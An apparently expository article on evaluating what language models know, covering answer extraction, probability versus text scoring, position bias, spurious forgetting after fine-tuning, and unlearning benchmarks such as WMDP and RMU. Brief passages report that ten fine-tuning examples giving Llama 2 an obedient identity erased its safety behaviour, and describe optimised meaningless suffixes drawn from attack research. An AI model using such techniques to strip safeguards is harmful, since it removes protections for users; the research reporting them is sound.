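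Evaluators increasingly use a second language model to extract answers, because it can recognise an answer in almost any wording. Yu and colleagues found that the regular expressions in the best existing test program extracted 74.38% of answers correctly, compared with 93.42% for a small model trained for the task. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract and mark the answers in their standardised run. They told it to look for the final answer, to ignore letters that the response mentioned only in passing, and not to correct or improve anything. The last instruction matters in a test of knowledge because a capable extractor could solve the question itself and credit a weaker model with an answer it never gave.

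Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4's marking on all 80 responses in a random sample. GPT-5.4 was also right on 113 of 120 difficult cases, in which it had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple extraction rule. Such cases made up about a tenth of all the responses. When it was wrong, it had sometimes credited an answer that the tested model had not settled on and sometimes missed one in messy text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently marked most of the stored responses and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of them, though two models can make the same mistake.

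Other checks have produced similar figures, but their design limits what they can show. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) extracted answers using regular expressions, with a language model as backup, and human reviewers agreed with the result on 98.7% of 1,280 items. On most of the benchmarks, the reviewers checked only items the system had marked as wrong or unreadable, which can reveal lost answers but not credit given by mistake. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, reports that its extractor was 98–99% accurate on 100 responses. In the one clear error, the model changed its answer partway through and the extractor kept the first one.

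A marking model can also answer a question instead of marking the reply to it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question and asked it to predict how many out of 100 readers would answer it correctly. In 118 of 120 cases, the model's most probable first token was an answer letter, so it was about to answer the question instead of making the prediction. A marking model could make the same mistake. In OpenCompass, a widely used test program, 27 of the 131 set-ups for marking with a language model quote a lettered question and then take the first A or B in the reply as the verdict. If the marking model starts by answering the question, the software records its answer as a mark. Guo and colleagues identified this weakness in the design, but did not show that all 27 set-ups go wrong in practice.

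### Re-scoring or running the model again

A tester who suspects that the software missed correct answers can re-score the stored responses with a new extraction rule or generate new responses. Re-scoring leaves the model's output unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the new rule, not from a different prompt or sample. A person can also check every newly credited answer against the response. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact matching, but prefix matching on the same run showed that it had written the correct letter on about 80% of the questions.

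A new run cannot prove this about the old one. It shows what the model does under the new settings, and its output can differ for unrelated reasons, even at a temperature of zero. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 mathematics problems with two programs for the same step of the network's calculation. The text differed on 55% of the problems, and accuracy was 90.2% with one program and 92.6% with the other. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences, which can change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens and, with it, the rest of the response. A gain of two points after a new run may therefore have nothing to do with the setting the tester meant to fix. Qwen3.6's gain of 85.9 points is far too large to explain this way. If a model runs on a company's servers, the company may also have changed it between the two runs.

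But re-scoring can recover an answer only if the model wrote one. None of the CyberMetric responses that the software rejected contained an answer, so no extraction rule could have shown that Foundation-Sec knew the material. Showing that required running the model again with a new prompt. Berriche and colleagues separated the effect of generating new text from the effect of changing the extraction method, and found that new text changed the ranking of the models more on five of the eight benchmarks.

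## Scoring by probability and scoring by generated text

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can score the model without having it write an answer. In this method, called log-probability scoring, software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. This can reveal that a model favours the correct answer even when its text is gibberish, but it can also give a low score to a model that answers well in writing.

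### Three scoring rules

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options and ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The software picks the option letter that is most probable as the next token:

answer = argmax over letters ℓ of Pr(ℓ | prompt)

("Argmax" means the item with the largest value.)

In answer-text scoring, often called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The software adds each option in turn and calculates how probable its words are:

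answer = argmax over answers a of (1/|a|) log Pr(a | question)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer, and log Pr(a | question) is the sum of those tokens' log probabilities, each conditioned on the question and the answer tokens before it.

In generation scoring, the model writes a response, and the software extracts an answer from it.

The three rules can give three different results. Suppose the question is "What is the main cause of the tides?" This table gives invented probabilities for four options and counts each word as one token:

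| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Log of the text probability | Log per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wind | 0.20 | 0.0200 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| B: the gravitational pull of the Moon | 0.10 | 0.0097 | −4.63 | −0.77 |
| C: the rotation of the Earth | 0.12 | 0.0039 | −5.55 | −1.11 |
| D: earthquakes | 0.03 | 0.0010 | −6.91 | −6.91 |

Letter scoring selects A. Answer-text scoring selects B, the correct answer, because its log probability per token is closest to zero. When the model writes freely, its most probable first token is "The", at 0.50, and the full response is "The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge, so the answer is C." Generation scoring therefore records C. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, but only answer-text scoring marks it correct.

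### Why the length of an answer matters

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. For option B, the product is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0097. "Wind" is a single token with a probability of 0.02, so it would score higher if the software compared whole texts. Dividing the log of each text's probability by its number of tokens removes this advantage. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) used this correction on 1,500 university mathematics questions, where a short option like "(0,0)" might appear alongside "no stationary points".

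This correction can also favor long answers too much. Suppose option C were "the rotation of the Earth on its own axis" and the model gave each of the four extra words a probability of 0.9. C's log probability per token would rise from −1.11 to −0.66, and C would beat B. The extra words are easy to predict once the phrase has begun, but they are not evidence that C is correct. Another correction divides an answer's probability by its probability without the question, so that common phrases gain no advantage.

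Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five ways to choose a model's answer: free generation, several versions of answer-text scoring, letter or number scoring, asking the model to rate each option, and measuring how similar each option was to the question in the model's internal representation. They tested four models on questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal language. Letter or number scoring worked best for three models, and free generation was slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. The models are now old and the questions covered one narrow subject, but if the pattern holds more widely, the choice of method matters most for small or damaged models.

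### When the probabilities are better than the text

Letter scoring needs only one set of next-token probabilities, so it can work even when a model can no longer write a usable answer. Suppose a damaged model gives a stray symbol a probability of 0.98, "B" 0.004 and the other three letters 0.001 each. Its text will begin with the stray symbol, but letter scoring still picks B. If B is correct, that could be luck. But on 1,000 four-option questions, a guesser would rarely score above 28%, so a score of 40% would be strong evidence that the probabilities carry information about the answers.

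Log-probability scoring also avoids extraction faults and the randomness of sampling, two of the reasons that Raimondi and colleagues give for preferring it.

Berriche and colleagues scored the eight models with downloadable weights in both ways on RedSage-Bench and on MMLU-CS, the 100 computer-security questions in MMLU. They ran the generated answers without the stop sequence that had silenced Qwen3.6. Five of the models show the range of results:

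| Model | RedSage-Bench, generated text | RedSage-Bench, probability | MMLU-CS, generated text | MMLU-CS, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% | 57% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1% | 84.8% | 78% | 82% |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0% | 73.8% | 66% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5% | 26.7% | 36% | 49% |

Gemma-4 scored 40.9 points higher on RedSage-Bench by probability than by generated text. On at least about 12,000 of the 30,000 questions, then, its probabilities favoured the correct answer but the software did not find that answer in its text. A tester who had only the generated text would have greatly underestimated the model.

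Most gaps on RedSage-Bench were much smaller, with a median of 2.8 points. Their direction also varied. Qwen3.6 scored higher with generated text on RedSage-Bench but higher with probabilities on MMLU-CS, so a tester cannot measure a model's gap on one test and use it to correct the model's scores on others.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may still recognize Canberra in a list. Letter scoring always tests this kind of recognition. Answer-text scoring hides the other options from the model, but the tester still supplies the wording of the correct answer. A model can therefore do well under either scoring rule without being able to come up with the answer.

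Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They asked about each fact in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models had more trouble with the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose from four options. The models wrote their answers in both cases, so the difference came from offering the options, not from reading probabilities.

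The same experiment suggests that failures of recall are common even in strong models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when the prompt contained the Wikipedia text leading up to them, but they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without a chance to reason first. The test was strict, because a model had to get each of four differently worded questions about a fact, two in each direction, right more than half the time.

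How hard an answer is to recognise depends on the other options. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used letter scoring to test three small models on 1,000 questions from each of four tests. On MMLU the models averaged 60.2%. Replacing the wrong options with names of unrelated cities raised the average to 98.6%. The same models scored higher because the correct answer was now the only option that fitted the subject.

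Song and Park also hid the question and left the options visible. The models still scored 32.5% on MMLU and 58.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short passage. Chance on HellaSwag is 25%, so a model can score well above chance there without reading the question. To check whether a model still has some knowledge, a tester should compare its normal score with its score when the question is hidden, as well as with chance.

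Letter scoring also forces the model to choose one of the listed options. When Song and Park replaced the correct answer with "No Answer", the models picked that option on only 17.1% of the MMLU questions and favoured a wrong answer on the rest. Letter scoring records such a choice as an ordinary answer even if the model would have written that it did not know.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports another bias: models favor well-known wrong answers whether the software scores the log-probability of the single letter or of the full text. The two methods can therefore agree on a wrong answer because it was more common in the model's training data.

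### Preferences for a letter or a position

Some models choose a letter largely because of its position in the list. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small models on HaluEval, where a model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. The published version always lists the correct answer first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when the researchers reversed it, so the 97.5% measured little more than a preference for the first option. Answer-text scoring, which involves no order, gave 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

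On an easy science test, four of the larger models in the study, including SmolLM2-1.7B, scored higher with letters than with answer texts, while three smaller models fell to chance with letters. A low letter score from a very small model may mean only that it cannot connect letters with answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the bias in larger models by running MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. They then compared the best and worst of the four scores. The difference was 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B with five solved examples in the prompt. For GPT-5.2 it ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but reached 20.8 points in Chinese. These models wrote their answers, so the bias also affects scoring by generated text. Asking a model to think step by step usually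 reduced the bias. For Qwen3-1.7B without examples, the difference fell from 15.3 to 5.1 points.

Researchers disagree about whether models prefer a letter, such as "A", or a place in the list, such as the first. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes an experiment that separated the two by moving the letters to different places, and the letter mattered more. Shuffling the options deals with both. Suppose that the log-probability of a letter is the sum of a part that depends on the option's content and a part that depends on the letter and its place:

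log Pr(ℓ) = content(option at ℓ) + bias(ℓ) + constant

If the tester rotates four options so that each appears once at every letter, and averages the results for each option, every option receives the same total bias and only the differences in content remain. This works fully only if the bias does not depend on the options.

Such preferences are especially troublesome when a tester compares a model before and after a change. Abbas and colleagues studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The most aggressive version they tried, which uses four bits, changed how often each of the eight models picked the first option. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, the apparent effect on accuracy depended on the scoring rule:

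| Scoring rule | Change after 4-bit quantisation |
|---|---|
| Answer text, log per token | +9.8 points |
| Answer text, total log | +0.8 points |
| Letter, published order | −13.6 points |
| Letter, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

The model appears to have improved under one scoring rule and to have lost much of what it knew under another. Averaging the results from the two option orders removed about half of the apparent loss under letter scoring, but the two kinds of scoring still disagreed. Across all the models and tests, the changes measured with letters and with answer texts had a correlation of only 0.10, although noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Rotating the options through every position raised it only to 0.13. Unlearning also changes a model's weights, so a fall in its letter score afterwards could come partly from a new preference for some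 letter.

### Looking for the answer in the wrong place

Letter scoring assumes that the model is about to give a letter. This was reasonable for early base models, which continued a prompt ending in "Answer:" in the same style. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so ranking the options by probability was a sensible alternative. Instruction-tuned models are more likely to start with "Sure", an explanation or a refusal.

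Verma found a case where the assumption fails badly. He scored the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways, using a model that his records identify as Qwen3-14B. With prompts in the chat format, generated answers scored 77.20% without solved examples and 75.20% with five. With a plain-text prompt and five solved examples, letter probabilities scored 75.80%. When the software used the chat format and read the letter probabilities at the start of the reply, the score was 21.10%, slightly lower than guessing would usually give.

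In the plain-text prompt, each of the five examples ends with a letter, so the model is likely to continue with another. In the chat format, the model begins a reply, which need not start with a letter. If it is almost certain to start with something else, the small probabilities left for A, B, C and D may have little to do with the answer. A tester can check for this by adding them up. In the tides example they total 0.45, so the model could realistically start with a letter. If they totaled one in a million, the tester should be wary of the ranking. One remedy is to start the model's reply with words such as "The answer is" and score the next token.

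The gap between scores from generated answers and scores from letter probabilities depends on the model. In the chat format, Verma found a gap of 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. He did not establish why the gaps differ.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, had earlier compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the generated text for six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, which scored 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first letter. They differed on 13.2% for Llama2-70b-Chat and on 9.0% for the best of the other models. A stricter prompt did not always help. On survey questions, one prompt included a sample answer, "Answer: C", to show the format. With that prompt, the first-letter method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, while the written answers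 were spread more evenly.

### Models that need to write before they answer

Some answers are not available at the first token because the model has to work them out. A model may solve a long multiplication correctly when it can write out the steps, but have no preference for the right option before it starts. Letter scoring measures that preference before the model can write any steps. This probably contributed to Qwen3.6's low score under probability scoring on RedSage-Bench, since the model normally reasons before it answers, though Berriche and colleagues did not test that explanation.

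Reasoning also helps models recall plain facts. In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, letting models think recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Scoring only the first letter misses facts that the model would have recalled after a few sentences of reasoning.

A tester can let the model reason first and then compare the probabilities of the answer letters. This includes the reasoning that is missing when the letters are scored immediately, but the result again depends on the model's ability to write coherent text. If the model is so damaged that its reasoning turns into repetition, the probabilities may be no better than those measured before it reasoned.

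### What a gap between the scores shows

A probability score far above the generated one, like Gemma-4's, is good evidence that the model can tell correct answers from wrong ones and that something is keeping them out of the recorded text. Letter bias alone could not produce a score of 86.6% on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly. The obstacle could be damage, a bad prompt, faulty extraction or a refusal, and the gap does not show which. For example, Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its text score there was zero, while the first-letter method still recorded answers. The gap also does not show that the model could name the answer without being offered it.

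When a model scores far higher on generated text than on probability, the low probability score is poor evidence that it does not know the answers. The model may have needed to reason first, or the software may have read the probabilities at the wrong position. The written answers do not prove that the model had stored each fact, because it may have worked some of them out or eliminated the alternatives. This usually makes little difference for a safety test, since a user who can run the model also benefits from its reasoning.

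Scoring by probability and scoring by generated text can both underestimate what a model knows. On RedSage-Bench, GPT-OSS scored 26.7% by probability and 25.5% by generated text, both consistent with guessing, yet it averaged about 85% in the standardised run. The two methods are not independent checks if the same prompt causes both to fail, or if the model reasons before answering and neither method allows for it.

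Two similar scores can also come from very different answers. Llama2-7b-Chat's two MMLU scores were only 6.1 points apart, although its first letter and its text disagreed on more than half of the questions. Comparing the answers question by question reveals these disagreements and shows which responses a person should read.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Outside testers often cannot make any of these comparisons on commercial models. Berriche and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the interfaces they used did not provide the necessary probabilities, and *GYROval* notes that commercial interfaces rarely do. Testers can still shuffle the options and count how often each answer appears in repeated samples. But if such a model refuses or produces gibberish, they cannot check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

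Comparisons between open and closed models therefore often mix two scoring methods. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by answer-text probability and closed ones by generated text, and counted any reply in the wrong format as an error. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, and the best closed one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90.9%. This 1.5-point difference is smaller than the median 2.8-point gap between the two methods on RedSage-Bench, so it is weak evidence of which model knows more mathematics.

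## Apparent forgetting after further training

A model's score can also fall because the model has changed. Developers often adapt a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This can ruin its performance on tasks it used to do well. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting, a name that implies new training overwrites old knowledge.

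Some wrong answers after further training may come from a model doing the wrong task, not from a lost ability. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 15 tasks in a row and then went back to the earlier ones. When one question asked how two sentences were logically related, a model that had once correctly answered "entailment" replied "Health and Wellness", a category from a later task that involved sorting questions by topic. The answer was well formed but belonged to that later task, so the model may still have been able to compare the sentences.

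*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) had already proposed a general account of such errors. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, a model first infers which task it faces and then applies the matching ability, and fine-tuning biases the inference towards the new tasks but leaves the old abilities in place. Kotha and colleagues tested this account on small models trained on synthetic data. They also found that changing the prompt could bring back abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed in large language models.

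### A test with invented people

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model learned and when, so it is hard to check what it has forgotten. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by training a small model from scratch on facts about invented people.

They had become suspicious after an experiment with Llama 2 7B Chat. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. It seemed implausible that ten examples could erase extensive safety training and ten more could rebuild it. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model without any safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

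The invented people allowed a much stricter test. There were 200,000 of them, each with a unique name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program drew the values at random, so a name gives no clue to the answers. (The employer's city is the only attribute that follows from another.) The model then went through three stages:

1. In pretraining, it learned from biographies of 100,000 people.
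2. In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about people from those biographies, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This taught it the question format but no new facts.
3. In Task 1, it learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people, so it had to learn their facts too.

Training on Task 1 took 62,500 steps (weight updates). Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps.

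To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took versions of it saved throughout training. They fine-tuned each version on half of the Task 0 questions, in one pass, and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to answer, but it could not supply the birthday of anyone in the tested half. Guesses would rarely be right, because there were 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities and 263 employers.

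The model still scored nearly 100% on this recovery test after the first 150 steps of Task 1, and 96% at the end, compared with 11% at the end without the practice. Zheng and colleagues call it spurious forgetting when performance falls but training that contains none of the old facts can restore it. They divide performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. A model needs both to answer correctly.

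Smaller updates delayed the collapse from about 200 steps to 600 or 1,000 but did not prevent it, so it was not just a shock from large early updates. The number of new people in each new task mattered more. The model forgot little with 20 or 200 new people, but the forgetting was much clearer with 2,000.

### Which weights moved

Zheng and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions in which each layer's weights moved at different stages, where 0° means the same directions and 90° means unrelated ones. In the first 150 steps of Task 1, the weights moved in much the same directions as they had in Task 0. The angle does not show whether they moved forwards or backwards along those directions, but during these steps the model's error fell on Task 1 and rose sharply on Task 0. The researchers concluded that the early steps were undoing Task 0's training. Later steps moved the weights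 in very different directions, especially in the lower layers, which process the text first.

A simplified calculation shows how such a change can hide information without destroying it. Suppose that a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to give outputs Y = WX. Training then adds a change ΔW that is at right angles to the old weights, so WᵀΔW = 0. The outputs change by ΔY = ΔWX, and

YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0

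The change in the outputs is therefore at right angles to the old outputs. The new outputs still contain the old ones, and subtracting the change would restore them. Without that subtraction, the later layers receive the sum of the old outputs and the change, and may respond wrongly. This calculation ignores most of what a real network does, and in the experiment the condition held only roughly, mainly in the lower layers.

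In the same simplified setting, the final output can shift by at most Lε(1 + δ)ᴸ⁻¹ times the size of the original input. L is the number of layers, ε limits how much each layer's weights change, and δ limits how large those weights are. The shift can build up from layer to layer, which suggested a remedy: freeze the lowest layers so that training cannot change them. All of the methods below reached more than 99% accuracy on Task 1:

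| How the model learned Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 0 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| Best existing method tested that stores no old data | 22.6% |
| Lowest eight layers frozen | 39.7% |
| Lowest seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% |
| 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.9% |
| 50% of the old data mixed in | 80.6% |

Freezing helped, but the model still scored far below the 96% the recovery test had shown was possible. Freezing would also protect any facts stored in the lower layers, so its success does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning damages the facts or the model's access to them. The recovery test is better evidence of which is damaged.

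Freezing can also hinder new learning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to update its facts, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. In the safety experiment, however, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%.

### Hints and meaningless suffixes

Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary language models. They call it pseudo forgetting when the original instruction no longer activates an ability the model still has. In one test, they gave a model the beginning of a correct explanation and let it finish the explanation and answer the question. Performance on two sentence-comparison tasks rose as they supplied more of the explanation, and eventually returned to its old level.

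The obvious worry is that the explanation gives the answer away. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the supplied part was enough to reach the correct answer without further reasoning:

| Share of the explanation supplied | Cases where it gave the answer away | Model that needed this much to recover fully on both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | none |
| 20% | 4.5% | none |
| 30% | 14.5% | none |
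| 40% | 24.5% | Llama 2 13B |
| 50% | 47% | Llama 2 7B |
| 60% | 70% | Mistral 7B |
| 80% | not measured | Qwen2 0.5B |

No model recovered fully on both tasks until about a quarter of the hints gave the answer away. When the hints were the first 20% of an explanation, few gave the answer away, and the larger models recovered only partly. Even these hints may have helped too much, because the tasks had only two or three possible answers and the beginning of an explanation can favour one without settling it. The model that wrote the explanations also knew the correct answers.

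The other test used no readable hints. For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. Software then searched for a string to add to the end of each question, swapping tokens and keeping the changes that made a chosen target text more probable. One string begins "!! Sounds striking!!!! Bo##". With these strings added, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and Mistral 7B reached 100% on one task.

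This is a cleaner test because the instruction stays the same, a person can find no clue in the suffix, and the model has to write the whole explanation itself. But the search for a suffix ran separately for every question and targeted either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation, so information about the answer could influence the choice of suffix. The search method comes from research on attacks that make models produce text the attacker has chosen.

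Sun and colleagues report no control using a model that had never learned the tasks. If suffixes made such a model answer correctly just as often, the 90% figure would be weak evidence of what the original models remembered. Searching for suffixes that produce wrong answers would be another useful control. A single suffix found using some questions and tested on others would be more convincing than a separate one for each question.

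### How many tokens the disruption reaches

Since a model builds on what it has already written, a wrong first word can spoil the rest of an answer. In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) tried to measure how many tokens matter. The method scores how well the model's prediction matches the correct token at each position in the output, then counts how many tokens in a row, starting from the first, score at least 0.7.

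For Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.85 at the first token, 0.72 at the third, 0.58 at the fifth and 0.42 at the tenth, which gives a depth of about three tokens. Wang argues that if training on a task shapes only the first few tokens, later training can make the model fail by disturbing just those. Repair should then be quick, and it took 9–13 seconds in cases set up as spurious forgetting, compared with 115–168 seconds in cases set up as real loss.

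These figures are weak evidence. Wang froze the lowest 30% of the layers to produce spurious forgetting, although Zheng and colleagues had used freezing to prevent it. Wang also writes that Zheng and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the output layer, but they found that the lower layers were crucial. Several entries in Wang's reference list have placeholders instead of authors' names.

### When knowledge really disappears

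Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed models long enough to see knowledge disappear. They began with an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. In the main experiment, after a model had learned all six versions of each symbol, they fine-tuned it on only three.

The model soon stopped writing the other three. But when they appeared in the prompt, it still predicted the continuation almost as well as possible, and its activations still represented them as equivalent to the versions it used. Both abilities broke down only after far more training steps, typically orders of magnitude more.

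The researchers found the same order of events in a small model that they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its activations still distinguished real French sentences from scrambled ones until about that step. When the researchers put French back into the training data before this distinction faded, the model recovered the language immediately, but it had much more trouble relearning it afterwards. A model trained on English and Turkish gave similar results.

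What separated real loss from apparent loss was how long training continued after the output had changed. Luo and colleagues explain this using the size of the training steps. Their training method changes each weight by roughly the same amount η, the learning rate, at every step. If the updates all push in one direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions vary at random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance d is therefore

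t = d/η for a steady push
t = (d/η)² for random drift

Halving the learning rate should double the time a change takes if a steady push causes it, and quadruple that time if random drift does. In the grammar experiments, the change in the model's output fit the first pattern and the loss of its internal knowledge fit the second. This suggests that random drift, rather than a steady push against the old knowledge, caused the loss.

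Another experiment supports this. The researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of the unwanted versions once it was low enough, and the internal loss continued at the same pace. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights slowed or even prevented the internal loss.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, reported a similar transition during instruction tuning. They tried to return models to their original state by training them on text like the pretraining data. Models taken from early in instruction tuning regained their original performance, but models taken from later did not.

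### A score that stays low

Knowledge can also survive when continued training never fully restores the score. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from different sets, such as two separate lists of cities. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from B's set. Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on group A, and then slowly declined.

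*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) had already reported a similar collapse within a few hundred steps. One of its headings calls the old knowledge "erased", but the text suggests that the stored facts may be largely intact.

Palit and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the change in the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible token) into two parts:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

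Here z(t) stands for the logits for one old fact after t steps of fine-tuning, c(t) is the average change across all group A facts of the same kind, and v(t) is the change specific to this fact.

Suppose the model's logits for one person's hometown are 8 for Boston, which is correct, 6 for Denver and 3 for Lyon, and only the new people come from Lyon. Fine-tuning raises Lyon's logit by 6 for everyone, so Lyon now has 9 and the model wrongly answers Lyon. It still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting the shared increase restores the right answer. If fine-tuning instead lowers Boston to 5 for this person alone, no correction shared by everyone can undo the change.

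When the researchers subtracted the common change from the logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on real facts it already knew. After they fine-tuned it on invented people, its accuracy on the old facts fell and then recovered. After they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, its accuracy fell and never recovered, even once it had learned every new fact.

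However, the model still stored most of those old facts. It could recall them again after the researchers removed a single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. A tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model had lost the facts. The edit requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which outside testers often lack, and the researchers tried it on only one pretrained model.

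### What quick recovery proves

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives the strongest case for inferring from quick recovery that knowledge survived. The practice questions contained none of the tested facts, and guessing would almost always have failed, so the weights must still have held the links between names and birthdays. With an ordinary model, it is much harder to rule out that the retraining taught what the test measured.

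Fast relearning is weak evidence on its own that a model kept the knowledge, because a model can also learn an easy task quickly for the first time. The useful comparison is with how quickly a similar model that never had the knowledge learns from the same training.

Recovery also doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have mistaken the task, its lower layers may have changed, or its answers may have shifted towards the new ones, and a little practice could correct any of these. Recovery doesn't show that the knowledge was accessible without changing the model, either. Before the practice questions, the model trained on invented people gave the right answer only 11% of the time.

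A recovery test's result also applies only to the version of the model tested. The bilingual model recovered French immediately when tested early in its English-only training, but the same test gave a very different result later.

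## When removing knowledge also breaks the output

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Developers hope to use it on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Lost knowledge is hardest to tell from damaged output after unlearning, because the developer wanted a score near chance. On most tests such a score looks like a fault and gives someone a reason to read the records. A model that has lost the knowledge gets that score, and so does a model that still has it but can no longer write an answer about the subject.

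Testing the model on other subjects does not show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only broke the output. Those tests would detect output that is broken on every subject, but unlearning is supposed to change behaviour on one subject only, and the damage may be limited to that subject. A model that writes well about history but produces gibberish about viruses can score the same as one that has forgotten only virology.

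### A test of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test for this kind of unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part has 1,273 questions, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also used it to test a different unlearning method.

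The benchmark uses proxy questions because publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would help attackers. The proxies cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. To check the proxies, the researchers also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Each model scored similarly on the public and unpublished questions, both before and after unlearning.

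WMDP uses letter scoring, so the software records an answer even if the model would have written gibberish. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that low-scoring models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". That inference is safe only if the low score comes from missing knowledge.

### Why RMU can produce gibberish

The same researchers developed an unlearning method called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It needs two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject (the forget set) and one about other things (the retain set). Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

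L = E‖h′(forget text) − c·u‖² + α E‖h′(retain text) − h(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activations at one chosen layer of the original model, and h′ is the activations at the same layer of the model being trained. E is the average over texts, u is a random direction, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a vector unrelated to the text. The second keeps all other activations where they were.

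(One version of the WMDP paper calls the method CUT and uses a different target. It moves the activations in the direction that leads from "You are an expert at" a dangerous topic to "You are a novice at" it. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, describe the random target that RMU uses.)

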